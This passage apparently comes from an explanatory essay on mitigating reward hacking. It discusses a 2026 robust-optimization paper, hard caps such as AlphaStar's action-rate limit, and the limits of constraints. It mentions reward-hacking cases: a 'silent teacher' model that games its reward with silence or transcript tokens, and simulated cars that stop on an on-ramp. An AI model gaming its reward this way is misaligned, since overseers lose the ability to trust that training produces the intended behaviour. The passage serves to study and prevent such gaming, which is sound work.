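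In *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026) call Laidlaw and colleagues' worst-case guarantee weak. They train the agent against the least favourable reward that has the assumed correlation with the stated reward, and report better worst-case results in all their test settings. Their bound on the true reward becomes positive at the same point as the earlier bound, so it certifies no additional policies as improvements, though it does change which policy training selects.

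### What a hard cap can and cannot replace

A hard cap of 600 actions a minute rules out 700 whether the anchor gives that speed a probability of zero or 5%. The cap also works in situations that never occurred in the human data, where a clone's predictions are least reliable.

But a designer has to choose what to cap. AlphaStar's designers limited its rate of action but not its accuracy. A maximum length or speed for replies would not have stopped the silent teacher. A minimum length would have, but a designer would have needed to foresee the silence to set one. Laidlaw and colleagues similarly argue that constraints in general move the difficulty from specifying the reward to specifying the constraints.

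Limiting the teacher to tokens that people commonly use would not help either, because line breaks and speaker labels are ordinary parts of a transcript. Similarly, the cars on the on-ramp had only stopped, which every driver sometimes has to do. A rule against such behaviour has to account for how long it lasts and what is happening around it, and may need exceptions for a breakdown or a traffic jam. A penalty on occupancy can discourage long stops without a separate rule if the human data and the discriminator represent ordinary stops well enough to distinguish them from abnormal ones.
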